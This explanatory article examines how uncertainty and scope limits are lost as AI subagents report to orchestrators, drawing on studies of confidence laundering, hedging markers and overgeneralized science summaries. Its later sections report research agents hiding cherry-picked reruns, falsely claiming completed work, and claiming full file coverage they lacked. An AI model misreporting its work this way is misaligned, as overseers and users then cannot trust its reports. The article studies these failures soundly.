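# How hedges are lost and confidence grows when AI agents summarize findings upward

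## What happens between a subagent's work and the orchestrator's conclusion?

A language-model agent is a large language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the results, and decides what to do next. In many current systems, one agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among other agents, called subagents. Each subagent works separately and returns a short report. The orchestrator combines the reports into an answer, usually without seeing the work behind them.

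A subagent may find something tentative, such as a pattern in a small sample or an untested explanation. It may drop some of the hedges when it writes its report, and the orchestrator may drop more when it writes its conclusion. The orchestrator then states a guess as a fact without any new evidence for it.

### Why orchestrators delegate

Orchestrators delegate work to subagents mainly to keep bulky raw material out of their own context windows. A context window is the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Performance declines even before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from September 2025, describes "context rot": the more tokens the window holds, the less accurately the model recalls what is in it. This happens partly because every token can attend to every other, so *n*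 tokens make *n*² pairwise relationships, and the model becomes less able to capture them as their number grows. Models also see more short texts than long ones in training.

The other reason to use subagents is that they can search in parallel. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from June 2025, reports that a lead agent with subagents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research evaluation. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic*, a blog post about that account, quotes the reasoning behind the design: "The essence of search is compression". The lead agent starts three to five subagents at the same time, and each runs several tools at once, which together cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. However, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

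Delegation doesn't always improve performance. *Deep Agent*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for a delegating agent in its Inspect testing software, reports no performance difference from a simpler agent on shorter but still difficult benchmarks. In *HERMES*, Li, Goswami and colleagues (2026) gave models competition mathematics problems and limited each agent to a context window of 8,000 tokens. Two large models did as well or better when they could launch subagents, but a small one, Qwen3-4B, fell from 37.1% correct to 16.2%, though training later closed the gap.

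### One delegation, step by step

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, a system for long web research, write the cycle down formally. The orchestrator composes a brief, *b*, with the task and whatever background it considers relevant. The subagent starts in a fresh context that contains the brief and none of the orchestrator's history. It then goes through rounds of thought (*τ*), action (*a*, a tool call) and observation (*o*, what the tool returns), and ends by writing a report, *r*:

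$$H^{\text{sub}} = (b, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_S, a_S, o_S), r)$$

From the orchestrator's side this whole investigation is one tool call, and the observation it gets back is the report alone:

$$o_t = r$$

The orchestrator receives none of the text between *b* and *r*, including any doubt that the subagent noted while working. Wording can change when the subagent condenses its investigation into *r*, and again when the orchestrator condenses one or more reports into an answer. In SearchSwarm both roles run on the same model, and Lan and colleagues prefer to describe the scheme as a single model managing its own context. This makes no difference to whether a hedge survives, because the copy that writes the answer never receives the material the other copy worked from.

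Deployed products work the same way. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for building on its coding agent Claude Code, specifies that the parent agent passes down only a prompt string and gets back only the subagent's final message. A developer can instead start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the parent's conversation, but the parent still receives only its final message. The parent may also summarize that message again when it answers the user, so anyone who wants the original wording has to ask for it. UK AISI describe running a subagent in an isolated context and returning a summary as the standard pattern in Claude Code, the agent framework LangChain and the coding agent Codex CLI.

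Subagents can also have subagents of their own, up to five levels below the main conversation according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. An agent in the middle may therefore write its report partly from other agents' reports.

An orchestrator can sometimes check its subagents' findings. SearchSwarm's subagents must attach a source link to every important conclusion, and the orchestrator often opens those links. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, page visits made up 26.4% of the orchestrator's tool calls and searches only 11.1%, which Lan and colleagues attribute to checking citations. This helps catch invented or misread facts, but it is less effective at catching lost qualifications, because a cited page doesn't show how many other pages the subagent never looked at.

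### How short reports are, and what prompts ask for

According to Anthropic's guide, a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and often returns 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrates this with a smaller session, in which a subagent receives a 120-token task, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 tokens, roughly one for every fifteen it read. Reports need to be short because many detailed ones would fill the orchestrator's context window again, as Anthropic warns users of Claude Code. The guide also cautions that compaction, a related technique in which an agent replaces its own history with a summary, can lose subtle details whose importance only shows later if the summary is too aggressive. A sample size is a good example of such a detail.

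Many published instructions don't mention uncertainty. According to the passage Willison quotes, a brief in Anthropic's research system needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. A sample request in the Claude Code documentation has a subagent run a test suite and "report only the failing tests with their error messages". A subagent that follows this request literally will leave out any tests it could not run. A prompt published by LangChain recommends delegation when the orchestrator needs only a subagent's output "and not the intermediate steps", but most qualifications originate in those steps.

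Slides on orchestration from UT Austin compare a vague brief ("Be thorough") with a bounded one, which asks for at most five claims, each with a link and the exact supporting passage, and tells the subagent to stop at three sources. The bounded brief is better, but its stopping rule limits the finding, and the subagent can return five well-sourced claims without mentioning that it stopped at three sources. The slides do give a "researcher" role the job of recording uncertainty.

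SearchSwarm's prompts go furthest in preserving uncertainty. The subagent must write a report that "surfaces remaining uncertainty honestly". It may cite a source only for what the source states or directly entails, must label sources it saw only as search-result snippets, and must name both sides when sources disagree. If it can't support a claim, it must drop the claim or flag the gap. The orchestrator must also name whatever remains unconfirmed in its answer.

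Some of these rules work in the opposite direction, though. The subagent should "prefer to say less than to include incorrect claims", which a model can satisfy by leaving out a weak finding. The orchestrator's prompt states that every question has a unique answer and forbids the model to "legitimize failure". It also forbids using hedges such as "consistent with" or "broadly matches" to cover for a missing source unless the model names the exact gap. This is a sensible rule against evasive writing, but the easiest way to comply is to delete the hedge without finding the missing source.

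Lan and colleagues tested their instructions as a package. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7 without a delegation tool, 50.0 with the tool alone and 57.7 with the tool and the full set of instructions. The scores count correct final answers, not whether hedges were kept in the reports.

Software can add a qualification that the model did not write. When a Claude Code subagent reaches its turn limit, the program marks its output as partial, and when a server error cuts a subagent off mid-text, the program returns the partial output with a note. Before Anthropic added these notes, Claude Code could return an error message as though it were the subagent's findings, and Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished. The notes cover only interruptions, so the program does not mark the output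 of a subagent that stops after three files because it has found what looks like an answer.

### What can drop out

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, such as "may", "possibly" or "suggests". A *scope limit* states what a finding covers: the sample, the place, the period, the conditions, or how much of the material the agent examined. An *evidential marker*, such as "reportedly", "according to the vendor" or "not tested", tells the reader how someone knows the claim. Reports can also state what the agent did not check, as in "I did not open the archived files". These categories overlap ("not tested" belongs in both of the last two), but they are worth separating because losing them causes different problems.

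A claim that loses its hedge sounds more certain, while a claim that loses its scope limit overgeneralizes, covering more than the agent looked at. A claim can keep its hedge and still overgeneralize, as "Retries may slow the service" does if the subagent only saw this happen on two afternoons. When a report doesn't list any unchecked work, the orchestrator also can't tell whether the subagent checked everything or didn't mention what it skipped.

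### An invented example: 3 log files out of 40

The following case is invented, though the task is ordinary; Anthropic's documentation names log files as typical work for a subagent. A web service has become slow, and an orchestrator asks a subagent to find out why from 40 log files. The subagent opens 3. In 2 of them it sees a burst of retries (repeated attempts at a failed request) shortly before the slowdown, and in the third it sees no such sequence. The text then passes through these versions:

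- The subagent's working notes: "Read 3 of 40 files. Retries come before the slowdown in 2 of the 3. They may be the cause, but this is untested."
- The subagent's report: "Retries appear to cause the slowdown."
- The orchestrator's conclusion: "Root cause: retries."

| Qualification in the notes | In the report | In the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limit: 3 of 40 files read | Lost here | Absent |
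| Scope limit: pattern in 2 of those 3 | Lost here | Absent |
| Hedge: "may" | Replaced by "appear to" | Lost here |
| Evidential marker and unchecked work: "untested" | Lost here | Absent |

Most of the distortion happens in the first handoff, when one agent passes its result to the next. The three files show that the pattern occurs in at least 2 of the 40 files and is missing from at least 1, so the true count could be anything from 2 to 39. None of this reaches the orchestrator, and neither does the fact that nobody turned off the retries to see whether the slowdown went away. That test matters because an overloaded database could cause both the failed requests and the slowdown, in which case the retries would be a symptom.

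The orchestrator drops the one remaining qualification, "appear to". It also adds the term "root cause", which implies that nothing deeper lies behind the retries, and the notes don't support that. A more careful orchestrator could have kept the hedge or asked how many files the subagent had read, but it could not have restored "3 of 40" from the report alone.

Lack of space doesn't explain any of this. "Retries preceded the slowdown in 2 of the 3 logs read, out of 40; they may be the cause; untested" is about twenty words and would fit many times over in a 420-token report. That doesn't mean a report format can reliably get a subagent to write such a sentence.

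### Certainty, truth and calibration

Suppose an engineer later runs the test and finds that retries did cause the slowdown. The orchestrator's conclusion would be true, but still stronger than was justified by the evidence the orchestrator had.

*Expressed certainty* is how sure a text sounds about a claim, whether or not the claim is true. *Certainty inflation* is a rise in expressed certainty from source to summary that no added evidence justifies. A reader can detect it without knowing what slowed the service, by comparing the two texts and checking what evidence was added between them. If the orchestrator had run the test itself before writing "root cause", the stronger wording could have been justified.

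*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often such claims turn out true. For a perfectly calibrated agent,

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

so that of all the claims it makes with 70% confidence, 70% are true. This is a property of many claims together, and a single conclusion about retries can't show it. Imagine 100 investigations like the invented one, each ending in a flat "root cause". If 40 of the conclusions are right, the orchestrator is badly overconfident. If 98 are right, the subagents' "may" was too timid and the orchestrator's wording came closer to the real success rate, but only by luck, since the orchestrator had no grounds for the change. A count of lost hedges therefore doesn't measure calibration.

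Lan and colleagues print a run that shows the same separation. SearchSwarm had to identify an Australian motorway from a list of clues, and one clue depended on whether the construction company Fulton Hogan had led INLink, the joint venture that built the first section of a national railway. The orchestrator sent a subagent to check, and it found a project page on which the venture's head was a project director from Fulton Hogan. That is decent evidence, but the text quoted from the page doesn't state which company led. The subagent asserts that Fulton Hogan led the venture, then writes that "all available evidence points to" this and calls the partner company's press material "consistent with" a lesser role. Its report ends with a "Key Finding" that Fulton Hogan "is confirmed as the lead company in both JVs". In its final explanation, the orchestrator cites the same project page and writes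 that the page "confirms it led the INLink JV".

The answer, the Coomera Connector, was correct, and the inference about Fulton Hogan may well be too. Lan and colleagues chose this run to illustrate good delegation, so we can't tell from it how often subagents overstate their findings like this. But even though the prompt required the subagent to be honest about uncertainty, it went from "points to" to "confirmed" within its own report, before the orchestrator read any of it.

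## Do subagents report the doubts they had?

In the Fulton Hogan report, a reader can at least see the wording become firmer. Often a report gives no such clue. A subagent may pick one explanation when another was nearly as likely, or stop after a tenth of the files, and return a report without a single hedge. The doubt is then missing from the first report, before any later agent summarizes it.

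Unreported doubts are harder to detect than deleted hedges, because comparing a summary with its source reveals no loss if the doubt was already missing from the source. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the agent's working record, the model's activations, or repeated runs of the same task. Researchers usually count a model as uncertain about an answer if it often gives a different one when asked again, whether or not it feels unsure.

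### Why a single answer hides a near-tie

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the format of a handoff can destroy uncertainty even when every agent works properly. Before an agent commits to an answer, it spreads its belief over several candidates. Call that distribution *π*. An interface that accepts one answer, *Φ*, turns the distribution into a single output:

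$$y^* = \Phi(\pi)$$

Suppose the subagent in the slow web service example is allowed to name only one cause. The probabilities below come from Shi and colleagues, who use them for a choice between three search queries.

| Candidate cause | Subagent A | Subagent B |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Overloaded database | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Network fault | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Answer returned | Retries | Retries |

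Subagent A is nearly certain. Subagent B gives a 64% chance that the cause is something other than retries, yet both return the same word. Entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, puts a number on the difference:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log_2 \pi(y)$$

This comes to 0.33 bits for A and 1.58 bits for B, just under the maximum for three options. After the handoff the orchestrator has one answer, with an entropy of zero, in both cases. It can still try to estimate how reliable the answer is, but any estimate *g* that uses only the answer must come out the same for both subagents:

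$$\Phi(\pi_A) = \Phi(\pi_B) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\Phi(\pi_A)) = g(\Phi(\pi_B))$$

If the orchestrator encounters A and B equally often and their probabilities are accurate, its best policy is to assign a 65.5% probability to every report of "retries", which is far too low for A and far too high for B.

Shi and colleagues call the result "confidence laundering", in which an uncertain decision arrives in a form that looks ready to use and the next agent trusts it too much. One of their examples is the question of where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The question is ambiguous because the film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The handoff reads "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack. Hans Zimmer was born in Germany." It doesn't mention Howard, so it gives the next agent no reason to ask about him.

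The mathematics is simple and correct, but a real orchestrator is usually better off than the one in the proof. Subagents mostly return prose, which has room for "retries, narrowly ahead of the database", so they can omit their doubts but the format doesn't force them to. The orchestrator may also know something about the subject, and it can open the cited pages. *Φ* always picks the top candidate, whereas language models usually sample their output with some randomness. If B's answers followed its probabilities, about six runs in ten would name a cause other than retries, though an orchestrator that delegates the task once would see only one run.

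### Four ways of handing over an answer

Shi and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty a reader can recover from different kinds of handoff. They used Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. They withheld the dataset's supporting passages, so the model had to write a web search query, read the results and answer from those.

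The model answered each question 20 times. Shi and colleagues grouped the answers by meaning and computed the entropy across the groups. Questions with widely scattered answers counted as high-uncertainty. A downstream predictor then had to identify these questions from what the first model handed over.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
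| Answer and a numeric uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and a signal from the model's hidden states | 0.874 | 0.893 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen high-uncertainty question as more uncertain than a randomly chosen low-uncertainty one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking by the bare answer therefore orders about 62 of every 100 such pairs correctly, and ranking by the hidden-state signal about 87.

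The third row is the most useful result for ordinary agent systems. A description in words closes about two thirds of the gap between the bare answer and the hidden-state signal, and it does much better than a single number. Hidden states are the model's internal activations, so passing them along requires access to them and a receiving model that can use them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that many systems can't meet these requirements, and that people can't read such a signal as they can a sentence.

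This is a position paper with a small experiment. Shi and colleagues chose the model because they expected its uncertainty to vary between questions, but it was uncertain about most of them. When run 20 times on each of 600 questions, it gave about eight different answers per question. Depending on their difficulty label, 77% to 82% of the questions counted as high-uncertainty under a strict threshold. If the handoff comparison had the same mix, a predictor that always said "uncertain" would be right about 79% of the time, which is higher than the accuracy in the first two rows and roughly equal to the third. AUROC is the better column to compare because it doesn't depend on the mix.

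The labels also measure consistency rather than correctness. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times counts as certain, so there is no doubt to report, and no change to the handoff would produce one. Even a doubt that the predictor can recover may not affect what an orchestrator does.

### Do uncertainty words track internal confidence?

Describing doubt in words helps only if the words vary with the model's confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. The standard was lenient, since a model could use "perhaps" in its own way, even for things it was quite sure of, as long as it did so consistently.

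For every sentence in an answer, they sampled more answers to the same question and had a judge model check which of them contradicted the sentence. The model's confidence in the sentence, conf(*s*), is the share that did not. The confidence behind a marker *E*, such as "I think", is the average over the set of sentences that contain it, *S*:

$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \text{conf}(s)$$

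If "I think" appeared in three sentences with confidence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, its value would be 0.6.

Within one dataset, these values predicted the confidence behind new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. On a different dataset the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26. So when an orchestrator gives its subagents different kinds of tasks, "probably" may stand for a different level of confidence in one report than in another.

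The markers also had similar confidence values. Their standard deviation within a dataset was only 8% to 29% of their mean, although the models' confidence in single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and Cohan also compared the order of the markers between datasets, at first counting "no hedge" as a marker. For Qwen3-32B the average rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 means an identical order, but it fell to 0.27 when they took "no hedge" out. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39, though one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, hardly changed. So a reader can learn something from whether a model hedged at all, but much less from which hedge it chose.

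Larger models used their markers more consistently, but the markers were no more distinct from one another. Liu and Cohan also tried a system prompt that told four of the models they were good at sensing their own uncertainty, and the markers became even less distinct in all four. They did not try training a model to hedge faithfully, and they did not isolate the effect of preference training, one suspected cause of overconfident wording.

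Conditions in this study were probably easier than in a typical delegation. The prompt asked the model to mark its uncertainty, which many briefs to subagents don't do, and the answers were short. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied longer tasks, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a run also hid overconfidence that appeared only late, when a subagent writes its report.

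Lin and colleagues also show that good confidence estimates for single steps are not enough to give a good estimate for the whole run. Suppose a conclusion requires five steps to be right, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. The conclusion is right 90% of the time if the mistakes always occur together, 59% if they are independent, and 50% if no two ever occur together. A subagent could honestly and accurately report 90% confidence in every step and still not know which of these figures applies to its conclusion.

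An agent may lose some of its doubt while it is still reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, tracked the probability a model gave to its final answer as it reasoned. It found that this probability rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong, and that it was higher when the reasoning had mentioned the answer more often. The model was growing more confident in what it had already written without becoming more accurate.

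*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) compares two versions of one such model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on questions designed to provoke hallucinations. The spread of the answer probabilities identified hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.899 in the version that answers directly, but 0.492, no better than chance, in the version that reasons first. The drop doesn't occur in every reasoning model, since one from another family kept an AUROC of 0.716. Both studies concern image questions and token probabilities, not written reports, but a subagent whose context is full of its own notes about retries could plausibly be affected in the same way.

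The confidence that models express in their reasoning is also a weak guide to what they do next. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave eight models documents that conflicted with what they knew. In six of them, lower confidence went with a greater tendency to follow the misleading document, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.23 in size and explained about 5% of the variation at most. The Claude model showed no correlation. The variation in its expressed confidence looked natural, but it depended on the wording of the instructions rather than on what the model knew.

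### What research agents leave out of their write-ups

Sometimes the working record shows directly that an agent had reason to doubt what it reported. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new technique for post-training, the later stage of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, after Epoch excluded out-of-scope improvements and allowed for Sol's slower training. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

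The write-ups gave a better impression than the transcripts. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. If scores are normally distributed around the same average, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above it on average, even when the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both agents recognized the problem, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, for some of the metrics, and Sol's omitted them.

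Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely mentioned the existing methods that the agents had drawn on in their reasoning. Similarly, the newer GPT-6 Astra never mentioned the SDPO method in its account, although it had searched the code for "SDPO" and built on a partial version of the method. It had probably seen the SDPO paper in training.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups from Sol and Fable 5 weren't directly untrue, so an orchestrator that checked every sentence against the logs might still miss the overstatement. It would need to know that the reported score was the best of several, which only the agent's working record showed. The test covers a few models on one task, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or just incoherent.

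Larger studies find overstatement in most of the work they examine. *Into the Unknown* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 submissions from nine agents, each working on 15 papers. In 85 submissions the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed work. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' claims with their execution logs in 119 runs, on tasks such as chip design and model training. Only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real.

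Good writing can make this harder to notice. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on real requests from users of a scientific AI service and had three judge models score the results. The average score was 7.33 for communication and 6.22 for scientific accuracy, and every model scored higher on communication. The two scales may not be comparable, so the size of the gap means little, but an orchestrator that judges reports by how well they read will probably trust them too much.

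Not all of these failures are unreported doubts. A wrong number may be a copying error, and an agent that mistakes one lucky run for an improvement may have had no doubt. The measurements are also imperfect. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies misattributed numbers in agents' papers, notes that nearly all the earlier evidence rests on expert review or a single judge model, validated only for whole submissions, if at all. The exact percentages are therefore somewhat uncertain, but it would take many judging errors to produce results this lopsided.

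Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, avoid part of this problem and come closest to the case of the 3 log files out of 40. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in the models' context windows. A program used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had looked at, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it. They still needed a judge model to classify what the agent claimed about its coverage.

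Even by this generous measure, the agents left out at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in the remaining fifth or so. Claude Opus 5 disclosed it in 25 of 61 incomplete reviews, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59. Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap, but it rarely claimed full coverage. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

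Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half. Requiring subagents increased coverage, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. They also quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The results don't show whether a subagent hid a gap or the main agent dropped the subagent's disclosure, because the coverage measure pools what the main agent and its subagents read, and the judge sees only the final work.

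## Do summaries keep the limits of the study they summarize?

Smyth and colleagues had to work out from tool calls which files an agent had skipped. Summaries of published studies are easier to check because the studies usually state their limits, such as who took part, for how long, and what the treatment was compared with. A reader can compare a summary with its source and see which limits are missing. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) made this comparison for 4,900 summaries from ten models.

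### The texts, the models and the prompts

Of the 4,900 summaries, 4,300 were of abstracts and 600 were of full-length clinical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee chose 200 abstracts, taking the 25 most recent research abstracts, working back from December 2023, from each of four medical journals (the *Lancet*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*), *Nature*, *Science* and two journals of psychology and behavior. They also chose 100 full-length articles that medical experts had summarized for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, so they could compare model and human summaries of the same articles.

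Four of the models were already in wide use in January 2024: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. One prompt simply asked for a summary, another told the model to "take a deep breath" and work step by step, and a third told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Some models received only the first prompt.

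Two experts then recorded whether the conclusions in each text contained at least one of three kinds of broad claim. As a check, a third researcher who didn't know where the texts came from did the same for 100 of them. Agreement was high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.79 and 0.95.

### Three signs of a broader claim

The first sign is a *generic*, a present-tense claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most" to limit it. Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, give the example "birds can fly", which people accept even though penguins can't. One medical abstract reported that patients who had a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis got more symptomatic blood clots within 90 days on aspirin than on enoxaparin, another drug that prevents clotting. LLaMA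 3.3 used a generic in its summary, writing that the study suggests "enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after these operations. The summary is broader than the abstract because it omits the 90-day limit and the osteoarthritis, even though it adds the hedge "suggests".

The second sign is a change from past to present tense. The past tense describes what happened to the participants, while the present tense implies that the result holds generally. In one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature atrial contractions, a type of early heartbeat, than avoiding caffeine. In ChatGPT-3.5's summary, coffee "does not significantly increase" them.

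The third is turning a description into advice. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" in people who already had heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered" as a preferred approach for these patients. This example is debatable, since "supporting the use" is already close to a recommendation. Added advice was also rare. With the simple prompt, all four older models removed advice more often than they added it; GPT-4 Turbo added it in 5 of 200 summaries and removed it in 7.

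In the invented log file example, "Retries appear to cause the slowdown" shows the first two signs.

### Results by model

The table gives the results for the 100 medical abstracts with the simple prompt. The last column is the difference, in percentage points, between the summaries and the original abstracts.

| Text | Contains a broad conclusion | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
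| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | +69 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | +45 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | +31 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | +30 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | +26 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | +21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | +20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | +14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | +11 |
| Claude 2 | 19% | −1 |

These differences are net figures. LLaMA 3.3's 69 is the 71 summaries where it added a broad conclusion minus the 2 where it removed one. Only 80 of the abstracts lacked a broad conclusion, so it added one in 71 of 80 possible cases.

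Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases across all three prompts. Asking for accuracy raised these rates. A lower temperature, which makes output less random, was associated with fewer broad conclusions.

Newer models often did worse. The clearest comparison is between the two LLaMA models, which the researchers accessed in the same way. The difference rose from 31 points for the older model to 69 for the newer one. ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both. No Claude model's summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts, though the figures rose with each version and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the threshold (*p* = 0.064). The researchers used most of the newer models through public websites, where the companies don't disclose the settings, so different settings could explain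 some of the change.

### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

On the full-length articles, the human summaries in *Journal Watch* did not differ significantly from the articles themselves. The models' summaries did, and compared with the human ones they had an odds ratio of 4.85 for containing a broad conclusion. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's:

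$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Peters and Chin-Yee describe the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which isn't quite right. If 10% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would put the models at 35%, or 3.5 times as many. If 30% did, the models would be at about 68%, or 2.3 times as many. The odds ratio and the ratio of shares differ more when broad conclusions are common. In the table, LLaMA 3.3 has 89% against 20% for the abstracts, about 4.5 times as many, but the odds ratio calculated from those shares is 32. The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for other factors, gives an odds ratio of 39. Peters and Chin-Yee again word this as "times more likely", although a share of 20% can't grow more than fivefold.

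The 4.85 figure also combines results from different models. Two thirds of the 600 summaries came from versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Compared with the same human summaries, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The human writers were specialists writing for clinicians, and Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a university press office might overgeneralize more.

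An odds ratio also doesn't show how much broader the claims were, since a summary with one broad sentence counts the same as a summary with ten. Nor does it show whether the broader claims were false, because the study compared wording and did not check whether they were true. A press statement from one of the researchers' own universities, Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, leaves out this limit and describes the result as "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

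### How well the measure captures lost limits

For the older models, Peters and Chin-Yee break the results down by sign. In all eight combinations of model and prompt, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion is identical to the number that moved from past to present tense. For GPT-4 Turbo with the simple prompt, for example, both numbers are 41. This is expected, because a generic is in the present tense by definition, but it means the main measure is largely a test of tense, at least for these models.

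Tense doesn't always show whether a summary keeps the limits of a study. One abstract reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but still mentioned both the adults with obesity and the comparison group, and its summary still appears among the examples of overgeneralization. A summary that left out both but stayed in the past tense would not count as an overgeneralization.

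Other cases are much more serious. According to one abstract, two specific weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but the drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. The summary left out the doses, the placebo comparison, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index, and it added "safe", which was not in the quoted conclusion.

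The choice of sources also affects the percentages. Broad conclusions appeared in 108 of the 200 original abstracts but in only 20 of the medical ones, so 88 of the 100 general-science abstracts already had one. Peters, Krauss and Braganza argue in *Generalization bias in science* that scientists themselves generalize beyond their samples by default, often without meaning to. With the simple prompt, the same subtraction for the four older models gives between 83 and 91 broad summaries of general-science abstracts, about as many as among the originals. The broadening that Peters and Chin-Yee measured in these models therefore comes almost entirely from medical abstracts, which tend to report results in the past tense. A careful subagent report would be more like those medical abstracts, so it would have more limits for a summary to drop.

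*LLMs Do Not See Age* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether summaries keep one limit of a study, the age group of its participants. Three models, all small or old, summarized the studies behind 44 systematic reviews. They kept age information least often when the participants were adults, perhaps because adults are the assumed default. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the finding also covers children.

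### Do later models still do this?

Newer models have replaced all ten that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues used, are several generations ahead of ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. No one seems to have fully replicated the study on later models, so we don't know what the table would look like today.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Matt Grawitch, who writes about AI and human decision-making, informally tested the three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the text to summarize. The broad claims did not reliably appear in the summaries. This is weak evidence, as Grawitch says, because it rests on a single article.

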